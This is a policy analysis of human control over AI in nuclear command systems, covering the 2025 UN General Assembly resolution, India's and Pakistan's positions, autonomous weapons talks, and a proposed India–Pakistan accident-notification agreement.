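Mexico led the drafting and began consulting other governments in July 2025. In the final text, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the Assembly takes four steps:

- It "demands" that people keep control and oversight of NC3 systems, with or without AI, until all nuclear weapons are gone.
- It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming this control, and affirming that their systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". They should also put the policies into practice.
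- It calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures, which states would work out in existing disarmament bodies and in regional forums.
- It puts the subject on the provisional agenda for its next session, in autumn 2026.

The resolution is not binding, even though it uses the word "demands", because the General Assembly has no power to oblige its members to keep control of their nuclear systems. It also asks governments to tell others how they carry out their policies, but only voluntarily and without prejudice to national security.

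The text does not define human control or oversight. It also leaves unclear whether the request to publish policies applies to India and Pakistan. Neither counts as a "nuclear-weapon state" under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so either could argue that the request does not apply to it. That argument would be awkward for India, which told the same UN committee that it is "a responsible nuclear weapons state" and does not need anyone's permission to describe itself that way.

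The preamble lists ways in which AI could contribute to an accidental or unauthorised launch, including malfunctions, intruders, automation bias, false outputs and less time to decide. The main benefit it mentions is that AI could help verify disarmament. It does not mention that software might reject false alarms. Several governments complained about this imbalance, with some justification.

### How the nuclear-armed states voted

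The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. No nuclear-armed state voted for it, and six voted against it, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic.

The reasons in the table come from two transcripts of the First Committee, where the Assembly debates disarmament, and a commentary by RSIS, a graduate school in Singapore. The transcript for Russia is the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), and the one for India is *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

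| State | Vote | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France | Against | The text left out AI's possible benefits for NC3 |
| Russia | Against | Too early; no shared definition of AI or human control; nuclear-armed states should discuss it first |
| Israel, North Korea | Against | No recorded explanation |
| China | Abstained | Similar to the other nuclear-armed states' reasons, according to RSIS |
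| India | Abstained | Concepts need more discussion; AI could improve NC3; a whole technology should not be stigmatised |
| Pakistan | Abstained | The text missed risks outside NC3 and differences between states' practices |

France and Britain voted against the resolution even though its preamble quotes their own pledge of human control, so opposing it did not mean supporting automated launch. The American position had a wider political motive. *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) reports that the United States, on a separate resolution about military AI in general, argued that settling AI's future at the UN would be "a gross violation of national sovereignty". It had voted for a similar resolution the year before. India and Pakistan were not among the ten states that opposed that resolution or abstained on it.

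Mexico softened its draft during the consultations to win more support. Egypt voted for the text but regretted that it had become less ambitious, and complained that the nuclear-armed states still did not support it. Switzerland also voted in favour, but objected that the text ignored the particular features of human control over nuclear weapons. It abstained on the paragraph about AI's technical failings, which it thought confused general computer faults with those specific to AI. That paragraph had the least support of any part of the resolution, with 94 votes in the committee and 104 in the Assembly, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025).

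Lawyers sometimes cite General Assembly resolutions as evidence of customary law, but that argument would be very hard to make for this resolution because none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it.

RSIS nevertheless calls the resolution a significant step because it gives all states a place to discuss a subject that nuclear-armed states prefer to keep to themselves. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Delhi think tank Observer Research Foundation, is more reserved and cites rivalry and uneven commitments as limits. For India and Pakistan, the resolution's most useful provision may be its mention of regional forums, since the two countries could agree on a measure between themselves without waiting for the United States or Russia.

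### India's position

India explained its abstention on 3 November 2025. It said that "decisions to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans" and that AI in NC3 was a complex subject on which states lacked common concepts. It also said that AI "could potentially have positive effects in enhancing NC3".

Indian officials have seldom discussed AI in nuclear command, so the last remark is notable. It suggests that the government wants to keep the option of using AI open, at least for tasks short of the launch decision, because a country that had ruled out AI throughout its nuclear command would have had less reason to object to the resolution's tone. The remark does not show that India uses AI in its nuclear forces or plans to.

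Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri repeated the promise on 24 February 2026 at the Conference on Disarmament, a 65-member negotiating body in Geneva that works by consensus. *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* (Ballawar, 2026) quotes his wording, which is almost identical to November's. Ballawar, who used to work with India's foreign ministry, reads the abstention as a protest against rules that neglect nuclear-armed states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This may well have been a motive, since India often objects to disarmament texts on such grounds, but India did not give this reason when it explained its vote.

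### Pakistan's position

Pakistan objected, according to RSIS's summary, that the resolution left out dangers that arise outside nuclear command, whereas India thought it too hard on AI. Pakistan's objection is reasonable, because the Indian Army's model for locating missile units belongs to its conventional forces. A rule about NC3 would not cover that model, even if its results reached the prime minister during a nuclear crisis.

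Pakistan's second objection was that the resolution overlooked how differently states manage their nuclear command systems and how much they disclose about them. This objection is in tension with Pakistan's calls for restraint. The resolution's main practical request was that states publish their policies on AI, and Pakistan has never published a nuclear doctrine.

In its 2025 paper for the UN, the Government of Pakistan proposed that the Conference on Disarmament set up a group to negotiate three measures:

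- a commitment to keep human control over decisions on nuclear use and not to replace human judgement in them;
- a ban on using AI to manipulate data in NC3 systems or to target those systems;
- limits on AI capabilities that could set off pre-emptive strikes.

In 2023, Pakistan asked the conference to add military AI to its agenda. Pakistan prefers this body because all the militarily important states belong to it and each can block a decision. That power to block also makes the proposal unlikely to advance soon. The conference has not produced a treaty since the 1990s, and Pakistan itself has long blocked talks there on a ban on producing fissile material for weapons.

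Pakistan's ambassador to the UN, Syed Haider Shah, restated the first two ideas in the Security Council on 24 November 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan warns nuclear weapons must remain under 'human control'* (2026), he said that "decisions on the use of nuclear weapons must remain under human control" and that AI systems "must never be used to target" nuclear command systems.

### What the two promises leave open

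In its sentence, India describes what it would do, while Pakistan makes a demand of every nuclear-armed state, including itself. India could therefore object that Pakistan has told others how to behave without describing its own system, and Pakistan could reply that India remains free to change the practice it described. Neither government has published a policy showing how it would keep the promise.

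The phrase "taken by humans" requires a person to make the decision. "Under human control" could require more, such as the ability to cancel an order after giving it, but Pakistan has not spelled this out.

Neither promise specifies which humans it means. A prime minister would satisfy both, and so would a submarine captain or a field commander with a Nasr battery and pre-delegated authority. A government could keep its promise about AI and still allow an officer with poor information to start a nuclear war.

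Pakistan's proposed ban on AI targeting of command systems would be harder for India to accept than a promise about launch. "Target" could mean choosing a command post for a missile strike, breaking into its computers, or tracking the radars that feed it. If Pakistan used the same radars for air defence and nuclear warning, it could argue that Indian loitering munitions searching for those radars broke the ban. Either India would then have to give up a conventional tactic it used in May 2025, or Pakistan would have to disclose which radars mattered to its nuclear forces. The ban would still leave India free to attack the same sites with weapons and plans that did not use AI.

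### The launch decision, or warning and advice as well

In recent years, governments have made several promises about human control that differ mainly in how much of the nuclear command system they cover.

| Statement | Wording | What it covers on a plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China, 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The launch decision |
| France and Britain | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Also the most important warning and advice, and carrying out the order |
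| Resolution 80/23 | "control and oversight" of command, control and communications systems | The whole system |
| India, 2025 and 2026 | "taken by humans" | The launch decision |
| Pakistan, 2026 | "under human control" | The launch decision, with a separate ban on AI targeting of NC3 |

The American and Chinese wording comes from a meeting between Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in Peru on 16 November 2024. It was the two countries' first joint statement of this kind, and it created no legal obligation. Biden left office two months later. A year after the meeting, the United States voted against a resolution that cited the statement, and China abstained. Neither vote withdrew the promise, but the two governments are evidently not eager to build on it.

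France and Britain had adopted their broader wording by 2022, when the United States joined them in using it, so Washington has used both formulas. The broader wording reappeared in 2024 in the "Blueprint for Action", a non-binding document that about sixty countries endorsed in Seoul at the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands and South Korea had started these summits in The Hague in 2023. Pakistan endorsed the blueprint, but India endorsed neither it nor the call to action from The Hague. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, fewer than half of the participating countries endorsed the final document, and the United States and China were not among them.

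Pakistan has thus accepted a promise that covers warning and advice, though its own statements at the UN mention only decisions on using nuclear weapons. In its 2025 paper, Pakistan similarly warned at length about automation bias and faulty early warning but proposed a commitment only on the final decision. It also accepted that summits outside the UN can be useful but questioned their legitimacy because not every state takes part.

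Suppose software at an Indian radar station labels an object as a ballistic missile heading for New Delhi. An officer forwards the label without checking it, a second program lists three possible responses, and the prime minister picks one with two minutes left. This meets India's promise and the American-Chinese one, because a person made the decision. Under the French and British wording, identifying the object as a missile would surely count as an action "critical to informing" the decision, so a person would have to be involved. But the officer who forwarded the label was involved, and a government could claim that this was enough. Resolution 80/23 also covers the radar software, but it does not specify what control over that software would involve.

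The Soviet false alarm of 1983 shows why the warning stage matters. A government could have replaced the officer Stanislav Petrov with a program without breaking a promise that covered only the launch decision. Removing such an officer would be even more dangerous in South Asia, where leaders would have much less time to question a warning.

There are still good arguments for a narrow promise that covers only the launch decision. Computers have processed radar signals for decades, and no one could examine every echo by hand. A rule requiring human control over the whole system might rule out filters that remove false alarms, or be so vague that every state could claim to meet it already. Russia was right that "human control" has no agreed meaning, though the complaint also served its interest in avoiding the subject. Governments can understand a promise about the launch decision and repeat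 it in public, as India and Pakistan have both done.

People can also be the less safe part of the system, as the helicopter shootdown at Srinagar showed. A rule that only placed an officer between the software and the prime minister would prevent some errors and introduce others.

The narrow promise not to let a machine launch nuclear weapons is worth having, but it addresses the least likely danger, because neither country shows any sign of wanting to do that. The broader promise addresses the more likely danger that a leader will make a decision based on a bad warning. To be useful, it would have to state what the officer must be able to do, such as see the original sensor data, compare it with a source that does not rely on the same software, and report doubts along with the label.

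### The follow-up in autumn 2026

Under resolution 80/23, the subject was due to return to the First Committee in autumn 2026. An agenda item allows debate but does not require a new resolution, and no resolution on AI in nuclear command is publicly known to have come out of that session by early December.

At the Security Council debate where Shah spoke, Secretary-General António Guterres also called for decisions on nuclear use to stay with humans. At a UN conference on 4 December, 75 countries that have committed to abolishing nuclear weapons urged the nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). This appeal is unlikely to influence India or Pakistan, which both reject the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

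### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human input. Governments have discussed such weapons for years in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that limits particular kinds of arms. India and Pakistan have both joined it. The talks do not cover nuclear command, but an autonomous drone that hits the wrong place in South Asia could start a nuclear crisis.

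Pakistan wants a binding protocol to the convention that would prohibit weapons that operate without human control or cannot comply with humanitarian law. In its 2025 paper, it called progress in Geneva slow and complained that the talks neglected the dangers to international security. India argued against a broad ban in a working paper in May 2025, the same month it sent loitering munitions into Pakistan. It has generally held that a binding treaty would be premature and that humanitarian law already applies to these weapons.

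Each country's position suits its military circumstances. Pakistan has more to gain from limits on a richer neighbour's technology, although it also buys and trains with armed drones. India wants to keep up with China, which would make it wary of a ban even if Pakistan had no drones.

India's resistance has softened somewhat, or the proposals have become easier for it to accept. It voted against the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. In December 2025 the Assembly voted 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, for a text encouraging work on a possible agreement "with a view to future negotiations". India neither opposed the text nor abstained, and it probably voted in favour, since it was taking part and had explained its position in the committee. The text left open what kind of agreement would result, so states could support it without accepting a ban. Support appears to have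 held up since, as Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives a similar total, apparently for the 2026 session.

The Geneva talks ended on 21 November 2026 with a decision to develop rules for autonomous weapons by 2028, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Opposition from the United States and Russia weakened the decision, and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that it left open whether the rules would be legally binding. The convention's members decide by consensus, so neither India nor Pakistan can have blocked the decision. The outcome is closer to what India wanted. Pakistan had hoped formal negotiations on a binding protocol would follow the conference.

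How much the rules would help India and Pakistan depends on which part of a weapon's flight they cover. By General Chauhan's account, the Indian munition that probably hit the Kirana Hills never found a target, so requiring a person to approve each target would not have prevented the accident. Limits on where and how long such a weapon may search might have prevented it, as might a requirement to bring it down away from sensitive sites.

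## Proposals for a binding India–Pakistan commitment on AI

India and Pakistan have signed no agreement on nuclear risk since 2007, and none of their existing agreements mentions artificial intelligence. Proposals to address this range from a single sentence about who may order a launch to a settlement of the whole military rivalry. A duty to report accidents falls between these in scope and is specific enough to draft and test against real events.

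### A joint pledge that no machine decides

Prakash Menon, a retired lieutenant general and former military adviser to India's National Security Council, made an early proposal in ThePrint in May 2023, titled *India should declare that AI will not be used to autonomously launch*. Bharat Karnad, who helped draft India's nuclear doctrine, replied within days in *A lot of Twaddle about AI and nuclear weapons, tacnukes* (2023) that India should not renounce AI in its nuclear forces before anyone knows what it can do there. He considers such early renunciation an old Indian habit of "giving up leverage before acquiring it", and cites Jawaharlal Nehru's support for the 1963 ban on atmospheric nuclear tests, which left India with the costlier option of testing underground.

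Menon's headline is only about launch, while Karnad attacks the idea of keeping AI out of the whole nuclear system, so they may disagree less than Karnad's tone suggests. India has since told the UN that people would make any decision to use nuclear weapons, which is close to the proposal in Menon's headline. In a 2026 commentary for APLN, Sahar Khan asks both governments to reaffirm publicly that they will not delegate launch authority to autonomous systems. A Pacific Forum brief likewise urges Indian diplomats to insist that AI cannot serve as nuclear commander.

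A joint pledge would reduce the fear that a false alarm could set off the other side's weapons before anyone intervened. It would do little about AI's role in warnings and advice. Waslekar (2025), in *A nuclear war started by AI sounds like sci-fiction. It isn’t*, calls similar assurances from the five biggest nuclear powers "true but misleading", because those countries use AI to detect threats and select targets. ORF, the Delhi think tank, also sees the debate moving past the "human-in-the-loop" question to the risk of inadvertent escalation.

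India and Pakistan would also have to agree on what the commitment's terms mean. American and Chinese experts have run into the same problem in unofficial talks, according to The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026). Jiang, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the United States and China cannot use identical language to justify different levels of autonomy. India's "taken by humans" and Pakistan's "under human control" already leave room for such differences.

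### Drones, air defences and cyberattacks

Sahar Khan also wants a dedicated channel for drone incidents, so that the two militaries could quickly establish what had crossed the border, what it had engaged and whether anyone had spoofed the track. Existing hotlines rely on people having time to work out what happened, which a swarm of drones, or a confident but wrong label from a program, might not allow. The channel could have been useful in May 2025, when Pakistan's military denied sending the drones that India said it was shooting down, but only if the officers using it had been more candid than the militaries' spokesmen were in public. It would help least if militants had launched the drone, because neither government could then give a reliable account.

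Each military would adopt her pause-and-verify rule for itself. During an ambiguous alert, automated air defences would need a second confirmation before they widened their set of targets. A similar practice could have saved the helicopter at Srinagar in 2019. The rule would slow the defence against a real attack, though less than if it applied to every shot.

Her last measure is an informal understanding that neither side will conduct cyber operations against networks close to nuclear command. The Lowy Institute's *India's military tech leap risks nuclear chasm* points out that even an attack on conventional networks may look to the victim like one on nuclear systems. Each side would have to know which networks to avoid in order to keep the promise, and neither will want to identify them to its opponent.

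### Notice of cruise missile tests

Several analysts want India and Pakistan to extend their 2005 agreement on ballistic missile tests to cruise missiles. Pellegrino points out in *Cruising for a Bruising* that cruise missiles can fly low along pre-programmed paths, which makes them harder to detect. Pakistan was the first to use the gap in the agreement. According to OODA Loop's *Pakistan Test Fires Cruise Missile*, it tested its first cruise missile in August 2005 without warning India, days after the two governments had settled the terms on ballistic missiles.

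Extending the India–Pakistan agreement on notification of ballistic missile tests to cruise missiles would reduce the danger that one side mistakes a planned test for an attack, but it would not cover accidents. The Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India Pakistan Missile Agreement* (2024) explains why India has little reason to agree. India's accidental missile launch in 2022 never became a crisis, so India saw no need for new rules, and accepting them would have conceded that Pakistan's criticism was right. India also presents its cruise missiles as conventional, and an agreement that treated them like ballistic missiles would undermine that claim.

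Frank O'Donnell proposes a more ambitious version in South Asian Voices' *Launching an Expanded Missile Flight Test Notification Regime*. It would join and expand the agreements between India and Pakistan, the United States and Russia, and Russia and China. In *Mitigating Miscalculation*, Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026) object that O'Donnell assumes China values missile notices despite ample evidence that it does not. Including China would address one of India's long-standing complaints, but it would also let a third government delay the whole agreement.

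### Pakistan's restraint regime

In September 1998, four months after the nuclear tests, Pakistan proposed a Strategic Restraint Regime in a non-paper, an unofficial diplomatic document. According to the Stimson Center's *Enhancing Deterrence Stability on the Subcontinent*, the proposal covered dispute settlement, nuclear restraint, conventional restraint and a standing mechanism for preventing crises. Pakistan made the nuclear part conditional on the conventional part. Feroz Hassan Khan, a Pakistani scholar and retired brigadier quoted in the article's South Asian Voices version, writes that India's refusal to accept conventional restraint contributed to the initiative's failure.

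Pakistan has kept the offer open. Its National Command Authority repeated it in February 2016, according to Dawn's *Nuclear restraint potential* (2016). General Mirza, then Pakistan's most senior joint-service officer, later called for "reciprocal measures for nuclear risk reduction", according to Dawn's *Gen Mirza seeks reciprocal steps from India for nuclear risk reduction*. Because the regime addresses the disputes and the military imbalance that cause crises, it would reduce more dangers than any other proposal if it worked, but it is also the least likely to happen.

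Pakistan has made narrower offers too. In 2012 it proposed exchanging information on nuclear safety and giving early notice of nuclear emergencies. India replied that multilateral conventions already covered these subjects, but the Stimson Center notes that the convention on early notification encourages neighbours to add bilateral measures. Some Pakistani scholars now favour starting with modest measures. Asma Shakir Khawaja argues in *Arms Control In The Third Nuclear Age* (The Friday Times, 2026) that, because a grand treaty is out of reach, the task is to build minimum rules of restraint before a crisis.

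### What the Americans and Soviets agreed

The closest model for an accident-notice duty is the agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 30 September 1971. A special working group negotiated it alongside the first strategic arms talks, and the two governments signed it eight months before those talks produced a treaty. U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* gives the text. Its main duties are:

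- immediate notice of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war;
- immediate notice if missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or show signs of interference, and this could create such a risk;
- advance notice of planned missile launches that will go beyond national territory towards the other country.

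In other unexplained nuclear incidents, each side may ask the other for information. Urgent messages go mainly over the hotline between the two governments. The agreement has no end date. India and Pakistan borrowed from it in 2007, including the phrase "as it deems necessary" in the article on safeguards. But they did not include a duty to report what warning systems detect, which would have been the most useful duty if an AI system gave a false warning.

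It is unclear how often either superpower acted on these duties. The false alarm that Stanislav Petrov dismissed in 1983 came from a missile warning system, but the outside world learned of it only after the Soviet Union collapsed, so Moscow probably never reported it. A government can easily persuade itself that an alarm it dismissed created no risk of war.

The launch-notice agreement of 31 May 1988 has a clearer record, since the United States and Russia still observe it. The text in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* requires each country to give at least 24 hours' notice of the date, launch area and impact area of any launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. Either country may withdraw on 12 months' notice. The launch notices go through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which are permanent offices for exchanging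 such messages. The Stimson Center has proposed the same kind of office for India and Pakistan.

President Ronald Reagan had proposed the idea in 1982, and negotiators had written it into the draft of a large arms reduction treaty. In May 1988 the United States suggested signing it separately, and the two foreign ministers did so that month. The large treaty took three more years. Pakistan could likewise suggest separately signing the parts of its restraint regime that do not depend on Kashmir or on the size of India's army.

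Alberque and colleagues find that modest, clearly defined notice agreements have lasted, while broader and more intrusive schemes, such as a joint American-Russian centre for sharing launch data, have failed. This supports starting with a narrow duty, though the finding rests on a few cases. Narrow agreements may also last partly because nobody gains much by breaking them. The 24-hour standard is spreading, though India and Pakistan already promise each other three days' notice. After a Chinese test in the Pacific, the United States and 40 other states called for at least 24 hours' notice of long-range launches, according to OODA Loop's *After China’s missile test, US and allies demand 24-hour warning next time*.

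### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

A correct notice can still fail inside the government that receives it. On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant XII research rocket from Andøya, in northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Officers at Russia's Olenegorsk radar station saw what looked like a four-stage missile that flew like an American Trident, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022). The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin. Russia Matters quotes him as saying he had used his "black" suitcase, which can be used to authorise a nuclear launch, for the first time. Russian observers soon saw that the rocket was heading away from Russia. The US European Command notes that reports differ greatly on whether Yeltsin came close to ordering an attack.

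Norway had sent its notice on 21 December, five weeks before the launch. The notice gave a window of almost four weeks and listed the rocket's four stages, but didn't include the fact that it was much bigger than its predecessors. Norwegian scientists had launched 607 research rockets since 1962, so a Russian official who read the notice might have filed it as routine. According to the Nuclear Museum, a bureaucratic error probably kept the notice from reaching Russian officials at all, while EUCOM writes that Russia knew of the launch but did not tell its radar technicians.

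On either account, Norway would have complied with a clause that only required it to inform the other government. If the clause had also required the radar centre to confirm receipt, Norway would have known from the lack of a reply that something was wrong.

### An accident-notice duty in five clauses

India and Pakistan could adopt the duty in a new agreement or by extending the 2007 agreement to cover dual-capable missiles and software failures. A workable draft might contain the following.

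| Clause | Draft |
|---|---|
| Trigger | (a) A missile, armed drone or similar weapon leaves without a valid order or goes off course, and may enter the other country, whatever warhead it carries. (b) A false warning of attack leads a country to raise the readiness of its forces. |
| Deadline | (a) Five minutes after the unit learns of it. (b) Fifteen minutes after the country discovers the error. In both cases, a written report within 30 days. |
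| Channel | A direct line from the air force operations centre to the other country's air defence centre, with the army hotline as backup. The officer who answers confirms receipt with a code. The centres make a test call every week. |
| Content | (a) Time and place of launch, number of weapons, expected course if known, and whether any carries a nuclear warhead. (b) That the warning was false, whether an automated system contributed, and which forces will stand down. |
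| Disputes | A written complaint, then a meeting of experts within 30 days to compare call logs with radar tracks. If they disagree, a neutral expert decides only whether a notice arrived, and when. A notice does not count as an admission of legal liability. |

The trigger depends on what happened, not its cause, so the two governments would not have to agree on a definition of AI. It also does not depend on whether a missile is nuclear-capable, the question that kept BrahMos out of the 2007 agreement.

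The duty officer must be able to make the call without asking a minister. This would be a kind of pre-delegation, though it would give the officer no authority to fire. The code is needed because software can imitate a familiar voice, as the forgeries of May 2025 showed. The neutral expert is a compromise, since India would probably refuse a court but asked for a neutral expert in the Indus waters dispute.

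### The clauses and a stray missile

The BrahMos missile that India fired by mistake on 9 March 2022 probably took off from near Ambala at about 18:40 Pakistan time. The draft would have required the unit to notify Pakistan's air defence centre, through the Indian operations centre, by about 18:45. The missile crossed the border at 18:46:45 and crashed at 18:50:29, so even a call at the deadline would have arrived before the crossing. Pakistani officers would have known that India had fired a single missile by mistake and that it carried no nuclear warhead. They could also have begun diverting airliners.

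Five minutes is a demanding limit for a crew that has just made a serious mistake. But even a late call, at 18:55, would have come two days before India's statement.

In a crisis like the one in February 2019, Pakistan might suspect a trick, since India could fire on purpose and then call it an accident to delay Pakistan's response. Reporting the number of weapons launched offers some protection. If India reported one missile and Pakistani radar showed two, Pakistan would know at once that the report was wrong. If there were only one, Pakistan would lose little by waiting a few minutes.

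The trigger for the reporting duty is too wide for wartime. India and Pakistan sent hundreds of drones at each other in May 2025, and neither would report every one that went astray. Once fighting had begun, the duty could narrow to weapons that land on or near a nuclear site on the lists the two countries exchange each January. That would cover the munition that probably hit the Kirana Hills only if Pakistan had listed a site there and Indian operators knew where their weapon had landed.

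### The clauses and a false AI warning

If an Indian program mistook radar interference for a missile heading from Sargodha towards New Delhi, India would not know that the warning was false during the eight minutes of the supposed flight. It would have nothing to report in that time, so the draft would not help the prime minister.

India could ask Pakistan whether it had fired, as the 1971 agreement allows in some incidents. India would learn very little from a denial, because Pakistan would deny firing whether it was innocent or attacking. An admission would be valuable because it would reveal an accident. However, asking would show Pakistan that India believed it was under attack, and Pakistan might then raise its own readiness. An agreement should therefore allow such questions and require an answer, but not oblige anyone to ask.

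The duty to notify would help once the eight minutes had passed without a missile landing. By then, India might have scrambled aircraft and moved missile units out of their bases in full view of Pakistani surveillance. Within fifteen minutes of discovering the error, India would have to tell Pakistan about it and say which forces were about to stand down. Pakistan could then check whether they did. Without that notice, Pakistani analysts might read the movements as preparation for an attack and recommend preparations of their own, much as both sides did in 2019, according to Mike Pompeo.

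India would not want to reveal what had caused its software to raise a false alarm, because Pakistan could then deliberately cause the same error. The draft would not require India to explain the cause, or to report an alarm that had no effect outside the command post. Pakistan would therefore never hear of many false alarms, including some that came close to causing a response.

### Which promises the other side could check

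A limit on AI would be harder to verify than a limit on missiles, which inspectors can count. The same computer can run a program that displays radar tracks or one that selects targets, and an engineer can swap them minutes after an inspector leaves. Even with full access to a modern AI model, an inspector could not work out from its billions of numerical settings how it would behave in a crisis that nobody had tested. Full access would also expose how a country detects and answers an attack. The presence of an officer would not prove much about human control, since he might approve whatever the program recommended.

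None of the nuclear agreements between India and Pakistan has a verification procedure. Adil Sultan, a Pakistani scholar quoted by the Stimson Center, thinks the two countries are unlikely to accept one without "a significant change in thinking" among political leaders. The practical alternative is to favor duties whose fulfillment can be observed in a country's conduct.

| Duty | What the other side could observe |
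|---|---|
| No machine decides on nuclear use | Published policy and little else |
| Pause and verify in air defence | Nothing, until a mistaken shot |
| No cyberattack near nuclear command | Intrusions that it detects and can trace |
| Notice of cruise missile tests | The test, on radar, and whether notice came first |
| Notice of a stray weapon | The radar track and wreckage, against the time of the call |
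| Notice of a false warning | Only alarms that moved forces visibly |
| Weekly test calls | Whether anyone answers |

A cyber commitment is especially hard to verify, because an intruder who is only spying can look the same as one preparing an attack. Test calls are much easier to verify. A month without an answered call would show that the arrangement had broken down while there was still time to repair it, though even a year of answered calls would not prove that an officer would report a real accident.

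Promises that nobody can check still have some use. If a government publishes a pledge of human control, the country's engineers and officers can cite it when a colleague proposes to break it. But the other government should not reduce its own precautions because of the pledge.

### Binding text or informal steps

Sahar Khan thinks India and Pakistan can lower the risks from AI without a broad treaty, and much recent experience supports her. In February 2021 the two directors general of military operations recommitted their armies to an earlier ceasefire in Kashmir and agreed to use their hotline to "resolve any unforeseen situation or misunderstanding". The ceasefire was still largely holding three years later. By contrast, the two governments took more than six years to turn the Lahore promise on missile tests into an agreement, and eight years to do the same for the promise on nuclear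 accidents.

Informal steps can also stay secret. UN members are supposed to register their treaties, which the UN then publishes, but two generals can agree which networks to leave alone without either prime minister having to defend the agreement publicly. Specialists on larger arsenals sometimes prefer less formal commitments too. Acton, McDonald and Vaddi propose five politically binding measures for the United States, Russia and China, partly to avoid overloading treaty negotiations.

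India and Pakistan promised in 2021 to use their hotline, but India did not use it when its missile went astray a year later, and the ceasefire gave way to heavy shelling in May 2025. A secret understanding is also weak because a new commander may never hear of it and a new government can deny that it existed. A binding text is more likely to end up in standing orders, and a government that wants to drop it has to do so openly.

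The case for a binding text is stronger for the accident-notice duty, because an officer who must report a mistake to an adversary within five minutes needs clear orders. The agreement should have no end date so that, unlike the 2007 agreement, it does not need renewing when relations are poor. Codes, telephone numbers and the names of command centres can go into a confidential annex that officers can update. An informal understanding is more realistic for cyber restraint, since a public text would have to describe what it protected.

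An informal commitment can also become a binding one later. The treaty against attacks on nuclear sites began as a promise at a press conference in 1985. The two air forces could start weekly test calls through an exchange of letters, and their governments could make the calls a binding obligation when relations allowed.

### India's objections and Pakistan's replies

India's broadest objection to bilateral arms control is that limits agreed with Pakistan alone would restrict forces India also needs against China, a stronger neighbour. Pakistani analysts answer that Pakistan faces those same forces. CISS's *Beyond Deterrence* argues that India has deployed against Pakistan every capability it justified by citing China. That is an exaggeration, since the Agni-V's range makes little sense for Pakistan, but India did fire BrahMos missiles at Pakistan in May 2025. The argument matters for any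 ceiling on weapons but has little bearing on a duty to report accidents, which would not require India to give up any missiles.

The same disagreement surfaced at the UN on 2 November 2026, when the General Assembly's First Committee voted on a text from Pakistan and Belarus on regional conventional arms control. It passed by 180 votes to 2, with only India and Israel against, according to The New Indian Express' *India, Israel vote against UN draft on regional arms control* (2026). The Indian delegate, Anmol Sher Bedi, said that conventional arms control was a global issue and that the UN Disarmament Commission had already produced guidelines in 1993, 1999 and 2017. Officials were blunter afterwards, according to Mishra's *India, Israel vote against Pak-backed UN resolution* (2026), saying that Delhi does not accept the idea of a conventional balance in South Asia and has held its position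 on the resolution for nearly three decades.

Pakistan replies that this imbalance is the reason for its nuclear policy. *Pakistan's Evolving Nuclear Doctrine* (Noor, 2023) traces the programme to Pakistan's defeat in the 1971 war, India's nuclear test of 1974 and a widening gap in conventional strength. India is unlikely to give way on this, and its willingness to vote almost alone suggests that Pakistani sponsorship in itself makes any proposal less likely to succeed. Even so, India may still be open to notices and hotlines, since the 2017 text that Bedi cited with approval consists of recommendations on confidence-building measures.

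The harder objection concerns terrorism. India holds that Pakistan sponsors the groups that attack India, which Pakistan denies, and that normal talks would reward such support. That is a reasonable case for withholding trade or cricket matches, but withholding an accident hotline is harder to justify. A crisis is most likely to start with a terrorist attack, and during a crisis an unexplained missile would endanger Indian cities as much as Pakistani ones.

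Pakistan also rejects no first use, which India adopted unilaterally. CISS gives the usual reason, that Pakistan lacks the territory to absorb a long conventional attack and may turn to nuclear weapons if its survival is at stake. Indians can fairly ask why they should limit their army for a neighbour that reserves the right to use nuclear weapons against it. Pakistanis can answer that the stronger side gives up little by making the pledge and that nobody can verify it. They are right about verification, but the same problem applies to the commitment to human control that Pakistan wants every nuclear-armed state to make.

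Pakistan has not joined the Hague Code of Conduct, under which 145 states, including India, have made a political commitment to give advance notice of ballistic missile launches.
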